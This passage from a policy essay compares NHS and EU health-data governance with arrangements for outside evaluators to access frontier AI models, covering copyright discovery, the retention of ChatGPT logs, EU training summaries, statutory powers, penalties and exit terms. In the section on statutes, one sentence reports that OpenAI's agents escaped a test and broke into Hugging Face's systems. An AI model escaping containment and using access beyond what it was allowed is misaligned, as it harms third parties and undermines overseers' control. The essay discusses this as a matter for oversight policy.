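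The board's test makes more sense because it depends on what someone can recover from a model, not on how the model stores it. But the test could make deep access harder to grant. An evaluator who can read activations and fine-tune the model has more ways to recover an address than a customer who types questions, so a developer might cite privacy as a reason to refuse. An evaluator can measure memorisation without removing any real addresses from the workspace. The developer can plant invented addresses in the training data and let the evaluator test how many can be recovered. For real data, the evaluator can report a count and leave the text in the workspace.

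Access to a model's internals raises the question of consent only when the model's inputs contain someone's information. Activations from an evaluator's own test prompts carry information about those prompts. But if the evaluator runs stored user conversations through the model, the activations may reveal what the users wrote, and the evaluator should handle them as carefully as the conversations.

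### Authors, users and bystanders

Training data are different because they clearly involve people. These include authors with copyright in their work, people others have written about, and users who typed their problems into a chatbot. Each group has different rights, and a single web page can involve more than one group.

EU copyright law gives authors something like an opt-out. Developers may copy lawfully accessible works for analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. This opt-out has the same flaw as the 2021 GP data collection, since an author who objects after training cannot remove the work from the model. A notice on the author's own website also does not cover copies elsewhere.

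In the US, developers rely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, two federal judges accepted this defence for AI training in June 2025. How a developer gets the books still matters. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In the New York Times's case against OpenAI, which began in December 2023, the court had not ruled on fair use by 2 November 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. By then the news publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works.

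In Europe, people whose information appears in what others have written have data protection rights, but developers seldom ask for their consent. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that weighs the developer's interests against the person's. A person can object, but only if they know the data are there. Users are easier to reach because the developer has their accounts, and OpenAI lets them opt out of having their chats used for training. That setting covers only training, so a user can't tell from it whether an evaluator or a newspaper's lawyer might read the same chats.

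### Inspecting training data in a locked room

The outsiders who have looked most closely at a frontier developer's training data are probably lawyers and their experts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California case brought by book authors, both sides agreed on inspection rules in September 2024. The data would be on a secured computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office, with no internet or other network connection. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reported that visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI provided, but could not copy any training data into their notes. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a magistrate judge then adopted the rules, so anyone who broke them would be disobeying a court.

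*Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (Rao and Crudo, 2025) traces this arrangement to the courts' long-standing practice of letting experts read an opponent's source code. Lawyers in other AI cases have borrowed it. The data holder usually also has to supply a guide to how the data are organised, and often software for searching them. In a case about AI-generated music, for instance, the plaintiffs could use a program that recognises recordings.

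Scale is the main problem. The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* cancelled a search for one of their works in one dataset because it would have taken more than six hours. At that speed, searching for a hundred books one after another would take more than 25 days. Rao and Crudo suggest that a developer could instead produce an index of the works in the dataset, or a hash of each, for authors to compare with their own. This would be quick and expose much less of the data. But a hash would miss an edited copy or a long extract, and authors would have to trust the developer's index.

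In January 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, rather than only letting them inspect data in a secure room (Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*, 2025). OpenAI had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, which would have included whole novels but not shorter extracts. It objected that the full dataset would end up on a less secure system. In response, the judge ordered a new security protocol, which is sealed, but still required the handover. Health bodies have been moving in the opposite direction, from handing out copies of data to providing access in secure rooms.

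The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), which covers related cases in New York, lets a party mark its most sensitive material "attorneys' eyes only" if disclosure would risk serious harm that less restrictive measures could not prevent. An author may therefore have to rely on a lawyer's word that their book is in the training data, whereas a patient in England can normally ask to see their own record.

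Inspectors also depend on the holder's machine and on what the holder tells them. In November 2024 the New York Times accused OpenAI of destroying data on a computer used for the inspection. OpenAI says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only had to rerun its searches. In July 2026 the Times and other newspapers made a more serious allegation and asked the judge to punish OpenAI, O'Brien and Noveck reported. They alleged that OpenAI had misrepresented for two years how well it could search its training data and chat logs, and that an employee's testimony contradicted its earlier statements. OpenAI's timeline of the case, which mostly lists its successes, runs to the end of October but does not mention this motion.

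An evaluator would run into the same difficulties. It would rarely look for a particular book, but it might want to know how much virology the training data contained, or whether its own test questions were included. A locked room with a slow search box would be almost useless for that, so the evaluator would need its own search tools and enough computing power to run them. It should also plant a few known passages in the data, with the developer's agreement, to check that the search finds them.

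### Twenty million conversations

The dispute over ChatGPT's logs shows that users' deleted chats can be kept because of a lawsuit between other parties. The newspapers in the case wanted conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's outputs, including chats that users had deleted. The district judge, Sidney Stein, kept the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were using them to infringe copyright. A user tried to intervene in the case to oppose the order but failed. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended later that year.

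The two sides also negotiated over a sample of conversations. The newspapers first proposed 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million and settled for 20 million. OpenAI thought it had agreed only to search the sample, while the newspapers wanted all of it. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample once it had removed identifying details.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the users had no stake in the case and no chance to object, and that removing names does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. It offered to search for runs of words that matched the newspapers' articles and hand over only the matches. The newspapers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant in this way, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

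According to Gizmodo's *The New York Times OpenAI Legal Fight Is Getting Mean*, the newspapers replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats. Wang accepted that users' privacy mattered but thought the safeguards were enough. She also considered the other conversations relevant, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how people normally use ChatGPT.

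Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, reasoning in part that OpenAI had no right to the least intrusive form of disclosure (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). OpenAI says it has complied, under access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, from before it had a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) noted that these logs had only recently come to light and that the parties still had to discuss privacy safeguards for them.

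OpenAI's privacy argument was good, but it also served the company's interests, since the logs could help prove the case against it. The judges weighed users' interests, but nobody in court was there solely to represent them. In England, researchers who wanted 20 million confidential records without consent would have to explain to the Confidentiality Advisory Group why it wouldn't be enough to search for the relevant ones, as OpenAI had proposed. The group might still have recommended approval, but it would have asked about that narrower option first.

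### The EU's public summary

The EU has taken a more modest approach. Its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the training data, but doesn't let outsiders see the data itself. The summary must follow a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, the provider must post the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, and can give less detail about licensed data than about other sources.

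The six-page template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data, as well as how the provider respected copyright owners' objections and removed illegal content. For scraped data, large providers have to list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they scraped from each, which probably includes national newspapers but not small blogs. Users can learn that a company trained on chats, but not whether it used theirs.

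Providers were slow to publish the summaries of training content that the EU requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The duty had applied to new models since August 2025, but models released earlier have until August 2027, and the EU's AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. The study therefore covers a period when providers faced no penalty for ignoring it.

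Even a complete summary would be more like a hospital's privacy notice than an inspection. People could use it to see where to look and to justify asking further questions. Evaluators could compare it with the datasets the developer shows them, and the developer would need to explain any that the summary leaves out.

### Sharing users' conversations with evaluators

The lessons about permission from health data apply fairly directly to an evaluator who needs real conversations to study misuse. As at the Royal Free, people's agreement to one use of their data does not cover another.

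A developer could offer an opt-out from evaluation as well as from training. But people who misuse a model have the most reason to opt out, much as Stein suspected of people who deleted their chats. Suppose a model has a million users and 5% opt out. If one in 10,000 of the remaining users is planning something dangerous, compared with ten in 10,000 of those who opted out, the evaluator could find at most 95 of these people and would miss the other 50, about a third of the total.

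Approval by an independent body would work better for this kind of study. The developer would tell users in plain terms that safety evaluators may read samples of their chats. The body, whose members should include users, would ask whether searching the chats could replace reading them, how small the sample could be and whether the evaluator could work inside the developer's systems. An opt-out could still apply to less pressing research, such as a study of how students use chatbots for homework. Developers would have to give up some control, since the body could also reject a study they wanted.

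### A say for people exposed to the risks

Some would go further and argue that the public should help decide who inspects a frontier model, even when no one's data are involved, because the model can harm people who never use it. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, for example, the patients suffer. They have at least as much at stake as the developer, which currently chooses most of its own inspectors.

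The case for giving the public a say in external access to AI models supports representation rather than a requirement for each person's consent. Opt-outs work for health data because a health body can remove one patient's record and still use the rest. An opt-out from model access would have no effect, because a developer can't exempt one person from the harm a cyberattack might cause. Requiring everyone's agreement would let a single objector block an inspection meant to protect all the others.

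Citizens' juries are one way to give the public a say. Health Innovation Manchester reports that, for a project on how the NHS shared data during the pandemic, the organisers chose 53 people to broadly reflect the population of England and divided them into three juries. A jury on frontier models could reasonably decide how independent an evaluator must be, what a company may cut from a report, and when the danger of a leak outweighs the public's interest in knowing. It would be badly placed to choose between two evaluators on technical merit.

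The objection that ordinary people don't understand AI well enough is weaker than it sounds, since most jurors in the 2019 study presumably knew little about NHS data contracts before they began. A better objection is that organisations can listen to a jury and then do what they had already planned. In January 2020, 82% of respondents to a survey commissioned with NHS England said they expected information about data partnerships, but in May 2021 NHS Digital gave the public six weeks' notice that it would collect everyone's GP records. A developer that convenes a jury should at least have to publish the jury's recommendations and answer each one before it next chooses an evaluator, and someone else should pick the jurors and write the question.

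## Contracts, legal powers, penalties and exit

A developer that promises to answer a citizens' jury, or to let evaluators publish, can change its mind unless a contract or statute holds it to the promise. A contract binds only the parties who sign it. If one side breaks the terms, the other can sue for its losses or end the deal, but it can also do nothing, and outsiders such as patients usually can't force it to act. A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator or prosecutor can enforce it. Health bodies rely on both contracts and statutes, while access to frontier models still depends mostly on contracts and voluntary promises.

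### The Federated Data Platform contract

In November 2023 NHS England awarded the Federated Data Platform contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, to a group of companies led by Palantir. It committed to only the first three years, starting in March 2024. According to its *Contract explainer*, NHS England could then extend the contract once by two years and twice by one year, up to March 2031.

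Palantir is a data processor under the contract, and its only right is to provide the platform to NHS users. It may not sell or market NHS data, even in anonymised form, or use the data to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. NHS England owns what it commissions, including the common model of how different kinds of record fit together, while Palantir keeps the rights in Foundry, the commercial software on which the platform is built. In an extreme event, NHS England can "step in" by taking control of the service and limiting access to the data.

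The ban on training AI models is clear, but NHS England has to discover a breach before it can act on one, and in 2026 it had to correct its account of which suppliers could see identifiable records. The ban also covers only data, so engineers who spend years learning how hospitals schedule operations can use that knowledge in Palantir's next product without copying any records. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had read the contract, told a committee hearing in June that it was the first he had seen that discussed know-how, and that this know-how belonged entirely to Palantir.

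Critics worry most about lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier only because leaving costs too much. NHS England replies that it can export its data at any time, that patient record systems remain separate from the platform, and that its own staff build and run many of the national tools. It has also set up an exchange where other suppliers can offer applications. A July motion by MPs, *Palantir and the NHS (No. 2)* (UK Parliament, 2026), objected that the supplier still controls key components and that the NHS pays a subscription without really owning anything.

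NHS England can take its records to another supplier, but it would probably have to rebuild the tools that staff have created in Foundry, retrain the people who use them, and run both systems at once during the change.

### Two more years

The first three years of the NHS Federated Data Platform contract end in March 2027. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, explains that NHS England had the option not to extend the contract beyond that date, which people often mistakenly call a break clause. NHS England had to tell the suppliers by December 2026 if it wanted to leave.

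Two parliamentary committees advised the government to drop Palantir's data platform. On 3 June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee identified Palantir as the most worrying example of the public sector's reliance on a few suppliers (Local Government Lawyer, *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"*, 2026). In July, the Health and Social Care Committee cited "serious mistrust" of Palantir among the public, doubts about whether the platform worked and the existence of alternatives in a letter (Health Tech World, *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*, 2026).

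*MP rejects Palantir's claims*, a news article reposted by the anti-nuclear-weapons group Salisbury CND, reports that Palantir's Louis Mosley urged ministers not to give in to "ideologically motivated campaigners". At the June hearing, one official made a more practical case for the platform, pointing out that 139 acute hospital trusts had signed up and saying that most hospitals had nothing as good. Wrigley disputed this, saying that locally developed systems of the same standard already covered 30% of the population.

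The platform's benefits are hard to measure. Foxglove says NHS England has admitted that it cannot show "cause and effect" between the platform and better results. A commentator in Digital Health News' *Pressure mounts from MPs on Palantir’s role in the NHS* suggested that NHS England might face a legal challenge if it ended the contract, because it had published impressive figures. That risk seems greater if a customer terminates early and blames the supplier than if it declines an optional extension.

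On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run for two more years and end in 2029. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that the government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027, a process expected to take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS must avoid being locked into any single technology. He did not say whether Palantir could bid again. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS".

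Marsden (2026) reports in *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* that ministers had concluded that removing Palantir now would be "too disruptive". Foxglove disputes this. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) points to Schedule 8.5, which obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support after the contract ends. The NHS therefore didn't need a new supplier by March 2027. If it had declined the extension, bridging support could have lasted until March 2029, when the extended contract will end.

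Foxglove seems right that ministers had more time than they implied, but bridging support and an extension give the supplier different incentives. A supplier providing bridging support is helping its customer to leave, so it has little reason to improve the platform or bring in more hospitals. Under an extension it has strong reasons to do both, which will also make the platform harder to leave. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) quotes a Palantir email to MPs about using the time to position itself better for future contracts.

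The new timetable is also tight. If the tender starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish about three months before the contract ends. If it starts after September, it will finish too late. The NHS may then need the bridging support anyway, or one of the optional single years. An independent review of the platform, led by Imperial College London, is due to report in 2029, well after officials will have written the requirements for the new tender. The Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) backs a call for an exit plan now, before anyone has chosen a replacement, which is sensible whoever wins the tender.

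The NHS weakened its position by preparing late. According to UK Parliament's transcript of the June hearing, an MP repeatedly asked NHS England's chief data officer whether a replacement could be in place by March 2027, and the officer eventually said, "I do not have an answer to that." NHS England had known the date since it signed the contract. An option to leave gives a customer little bargaining power if the supplier can see that the customer has no alternative.

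### What the NHS should get in return

In the platform contract the NHS pays the company. In most data partnerships the money should go the other way, and NHS England has four rules for setting the terms:

- The cost of access should not prevent good uses of data.
- The NHS always charges a fee.
- The fee depends on how the recipient will use the data and not on who the recipient is.
- The NHS shares in any commercial value, in proportion to its contribution.

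Under separate government principles, NHS bodies should also refuse exclusive deals, because a company with sole access could keep rivals from developing something better.

NHS England recommends charging non-commercial users the marginal cost of services such as data preparation, and commercial users the full cost including overheads. Suppose a dataset takes £4,000 of staff time to prepare, and its share of buildings and management comes to £6,000. A university team that will give its results away would pay £4,000, and a company or university that plans to sell a product would pay £10,000. The company might also owe a royalty or a payment when the product reaches the market. If a non-commercial project turns out to be worth money, a "consent to commercialise" clause obliges the parties to negotiate a share before anyone sells anything.

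NHS England acknowledges that few partnerships make money, so the fee matters more often than the royalty. The rules are mandatory only for certain national investments. Lagerstedt (2023), writing for Understanding Patient Data, welcomed the principle of sharing value but expected some NHS bodies to secure better terms than others. She reported a concern that charging by use could price out small charities and academic teams.

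By the NHS's reasoning, a company should pay at least part of the cost when a government institute tests its AI model. If the test is free, taxpayers pay for the specialists and the company gets an expert examination of its product. The company may fix a weakness before customers find it, and it can tell them that a government has tested the model. RUSI suggests that a company may also gain commercially from being a trusted partner of the US government.

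An institute that depended on fees from the companies it tested might become reluctant to upset them. Medicines regulators handle this by charging fees that companies owe whatever the result. A levy on all large developers, set by law and collected by someone other than the testers, would have the same advantage. Until such a levy exists, an institute can ask for things other than money, such as computing power, permission to publish its methods and enough time to do the work properly. Free access is fairer for nonprofits and academics, because they produce a public benefit and have no product to sell.

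The ban on exclusive health data deals is easier to apply to AI access. An institute shouldn't agree to withhold a general safety lesson from other developers just because it learned it from one company's model. A government that insists on seeing a model first is also asking for a kind of exclusivity, though there may be good security reasons for a short head start.

### Permits under the European Health Data Space

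The European Union is replacing much of this negotiation with law. The European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025 and will require hospitals, companies and other holders of health data to make records available for approved secondary uses. It does not apply in the UK.

A researcher in Lyon who wants hospital records from several countries will apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up. The application will state the purpose, the data needed and the safeguards. The body normally has three months to decide, and can take three more for a difficult case. If it grants a permit, the hospitals must supply the data. The researcher works on the data in a secure processing environment and may take out only non-personal results, which must be published within 18 months of finishing the work.

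The regulation contains closed lists of what people may and may not do with the data. Permitted purposes include scientific research, official statistics, public health policy, teaching and improving care. Research includes developing products and training or testing algorithms, so companies can apply as well as universities. Nobody may use the data to set someone's insurance premium, refuse them credit or a job, target advertising, or develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. Patients can opt out, although member states may override this for some important public purposes.

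A body that finds misuse can revoke the permit and bar the user from access for up to five years. Fines for less serious breaches reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They rise to €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher, for using data for a banned purpose, removing personal data from the secure environment or trying to re-identify patients.

Most of these rules apply from March 2029, but those for some categories of data, including genetic and clinical trial data, apply from March 2031. Nobody yet knows whether the access bodies will meet their deadlines or impose large fines.

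The most useful feature for frontier AI is that the data holder doesn't decide who gets access. The holder can warn the access body that the data contain trade secrets, and the body can then require protection, or refuse the application if no protection would be enough. A similar body for frontier models could hear a developer's security objections without letting the developer choose its own examiners. It would receive far fewer applications than a health data body, so it could consider each one carefully. It would need staff who understood the models. It would also need strong security, because an attacker could learn from its files what each developer most wanted to protect.

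### Powers to see a frontier model

No such body exists for AI models, and existing powers vary widely. The table shows where each arrangement stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What it provides | If the developer refuses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institute agreements | Testing before and after release | Nothing beyond bad publicity and a worse relationship | In use, voluntary |
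| US executive order of June 2026 | A government preview before other partners | No stated penalty, because the preview is voluntary | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access for the European Commission or experts it appoints | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | The company loses an easy way to show that it complies with the Act | In force for companies that signed |
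| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and incident reports | Depends on the final text | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation by unlicensed evaluators | Depends on the final text | Circulated in draft |

The institutes' first agreements with developers relied on goodwill. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The UK government later signed memorandums with both companies that were expressly not legally binding. Such agreements are quick to make and easy to adapt, and developers may share more with a tester that can't punish them. But an institute can't insist on seeing a model that a company would prefer to withhold, even though those are the models it most needs to see.

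The executive order is also voluntary, although RUSI questions how free a company is to refuse. The US government has other ways to apply pressure, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic ten days later. A company that expects to sell to the government, or fears similar treatment, has good reason to volunteer. RUSI argues that without a common standard, each developer faces this pressure alone. The classified threshold adds to the problem because outsiders cannot tell which models qualify or whether the government treats all companies alike.

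The EU's power is easier to examine because the law is public. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model when the documents a company has supplied aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The request must state the reasons, the deadline and the possible fine. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so outside evaluators could gain access without the developer's invitation. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million for refusing.

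Article 92 is a power to investigate, but most testing happens long before an investigation opens. The code of practice covers more of this routine testing. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to give some independent researchers free access after release, not to train on the researchers' tests without permission, and not to sue those who test in good faith. The last two promises resemble terms that evaluators would otherwise have to negotiate. However, a company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and each company largely decides what counts as "appropriate" access.

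Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties would increase with their size and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessment. The bill would also replace differing state rules with national standards.

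OpenAI supports requiring independent audits of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). No AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

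In October, Politico published the draft legislation that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic would rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

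If evaluators didn't need licences, a new research group could start work without waiting for an agency to approve it, and the government couldn't use licences to shut out its critics. But a company could also meet its legal duty by hiring an inexperienced or friendly evaluator. If there is no licence, the law should at least stop the company from choosing its evaluator alone.

A statute can also miss serious incidents. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. A contract could have been broader, requiring notice of any unauthorised access. Evaluators would benefit from keeping such clauses even once a law is in place.

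### What misuse costs the person responsible

Most of these laws penalise developers that withhold access. Recipients who misuse access face different remedies, none of which works equally well on everyone.

| Remedy | Example | Whom it might deter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A developer closes an evaluator's account | An evaluator who needs access for the next study | It comes after any copy has left |
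| Exclusion | Up to five years without access to EU health data | Universities and companies that depend on the data | The offender may use someone else's login |
| Damages | A developer sues for breach of contract | A company with money to lose | A small nonprofit could never pay for a stolen model |
| Regulatory fine | Up to 4% of turnover for misusing EU health data | Large companies | A thief abroad won't pay it |
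| Prison | Up to 15 years in the US for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government | Staff and evaluators within reach of the courts | It can't reach people whom another state protects |

Suspension is the quickest of these and probably the most useful for ordinary carelessness. But when UK Biobank closed its platform after the listings on Xianyu, it also locked out thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong. A developer that can suspend an evaluator at will could also use a minor breach as an excuse to remove a critic. The contract should therefore separate an immediate security freeze, which might last a few days, from a permanent ban, which someone independent should approve.

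A simple model of a thief's decision shows why fines have limits. Let $B$ be the value of the stolen asset to the thief, $q$ the chance that the theft succeeds, $C$ the cost of trying, $p$ the chance of punishment and $F$ the size of the penalty. The attempt is worthwhile if

$$qB > C + pF.$$

A €20 million fine with a one in 20 chance of being imposed adds only €1 million to the expected cost of theft. Raising the maximum fine therefore deters theft less than it appears to if theft often goes unnoticed.

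For a state-backed thief, $B$ may be enormous, because a frontier model costs so much to build, and $pF$ is close to zero. Losing research access wouldn't deter a foreign intelligence service, and the service can keep its officers out of countries that would arrest them. Prison is the only remedy in the table that might make a difference, because the service may need help from someone inside the company or the evaluator, who lives and works within reach of the courts. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China.

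A developer has to work on $q$ and $C$ to counter the service itself, using safeguards such as export caps and hardware that keeps the weights encrypted. Fines can still help indirectly, because a university or evaluator that would owe a large sum if someone stole its login has a strong reason to protect it. The law should scale the fine to how careless the institution was, or small evaluators will decide that deep access is too risky to accept.

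### Who can walk away

A party's power to end a partnership depends less on who owns the asset than on whose work would stop if the partnership ended. The NHS owns its records and can export them, but it decided that it could not leave Palantir within four months. A hospital that schedules operations through a supplier's software needs that supplier every day. Anthropic or OpenAI could end an evaluator's access immediately and keep training models, because a developer doesn't need its evaluator to run its business.

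An evaluator can also leave, and a public resignation would embarrass the company. But it can resign only once, and afterwards it knows less about the models. An evaluator that hired staff for a single developer's project may also still have to pay them after it leaves.

A contract could reduce the imbalance by borrowing the idea behind Schedule 8.5. A developer that ended an evaluation early would have to keep the evaluator's access open for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, so that the evaluator could finish tests already under way and check its results. The developer could shorten the period only for a specific security breach. On leaving, the evaluator would delete confidential material and confirm the deletion in writing, but would keep enough of its own records to defend its findings. The developer's commitment would be far stronger if a law required each large developer to have an evaluator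 at all times, because a developer that dismissed one would then have to find another.

As hospitals and ministries build services on frontier models, they will depend on developers much as the NHS depends on Palantir. A hospital abroad could have done nothing about the order that cut off Anthropic's customers in June. A public body that buys access to a model should test a replacement before it needs one, keep its prompts and test results in a form that works with other models, and begin planning its exit when it signs the contract.
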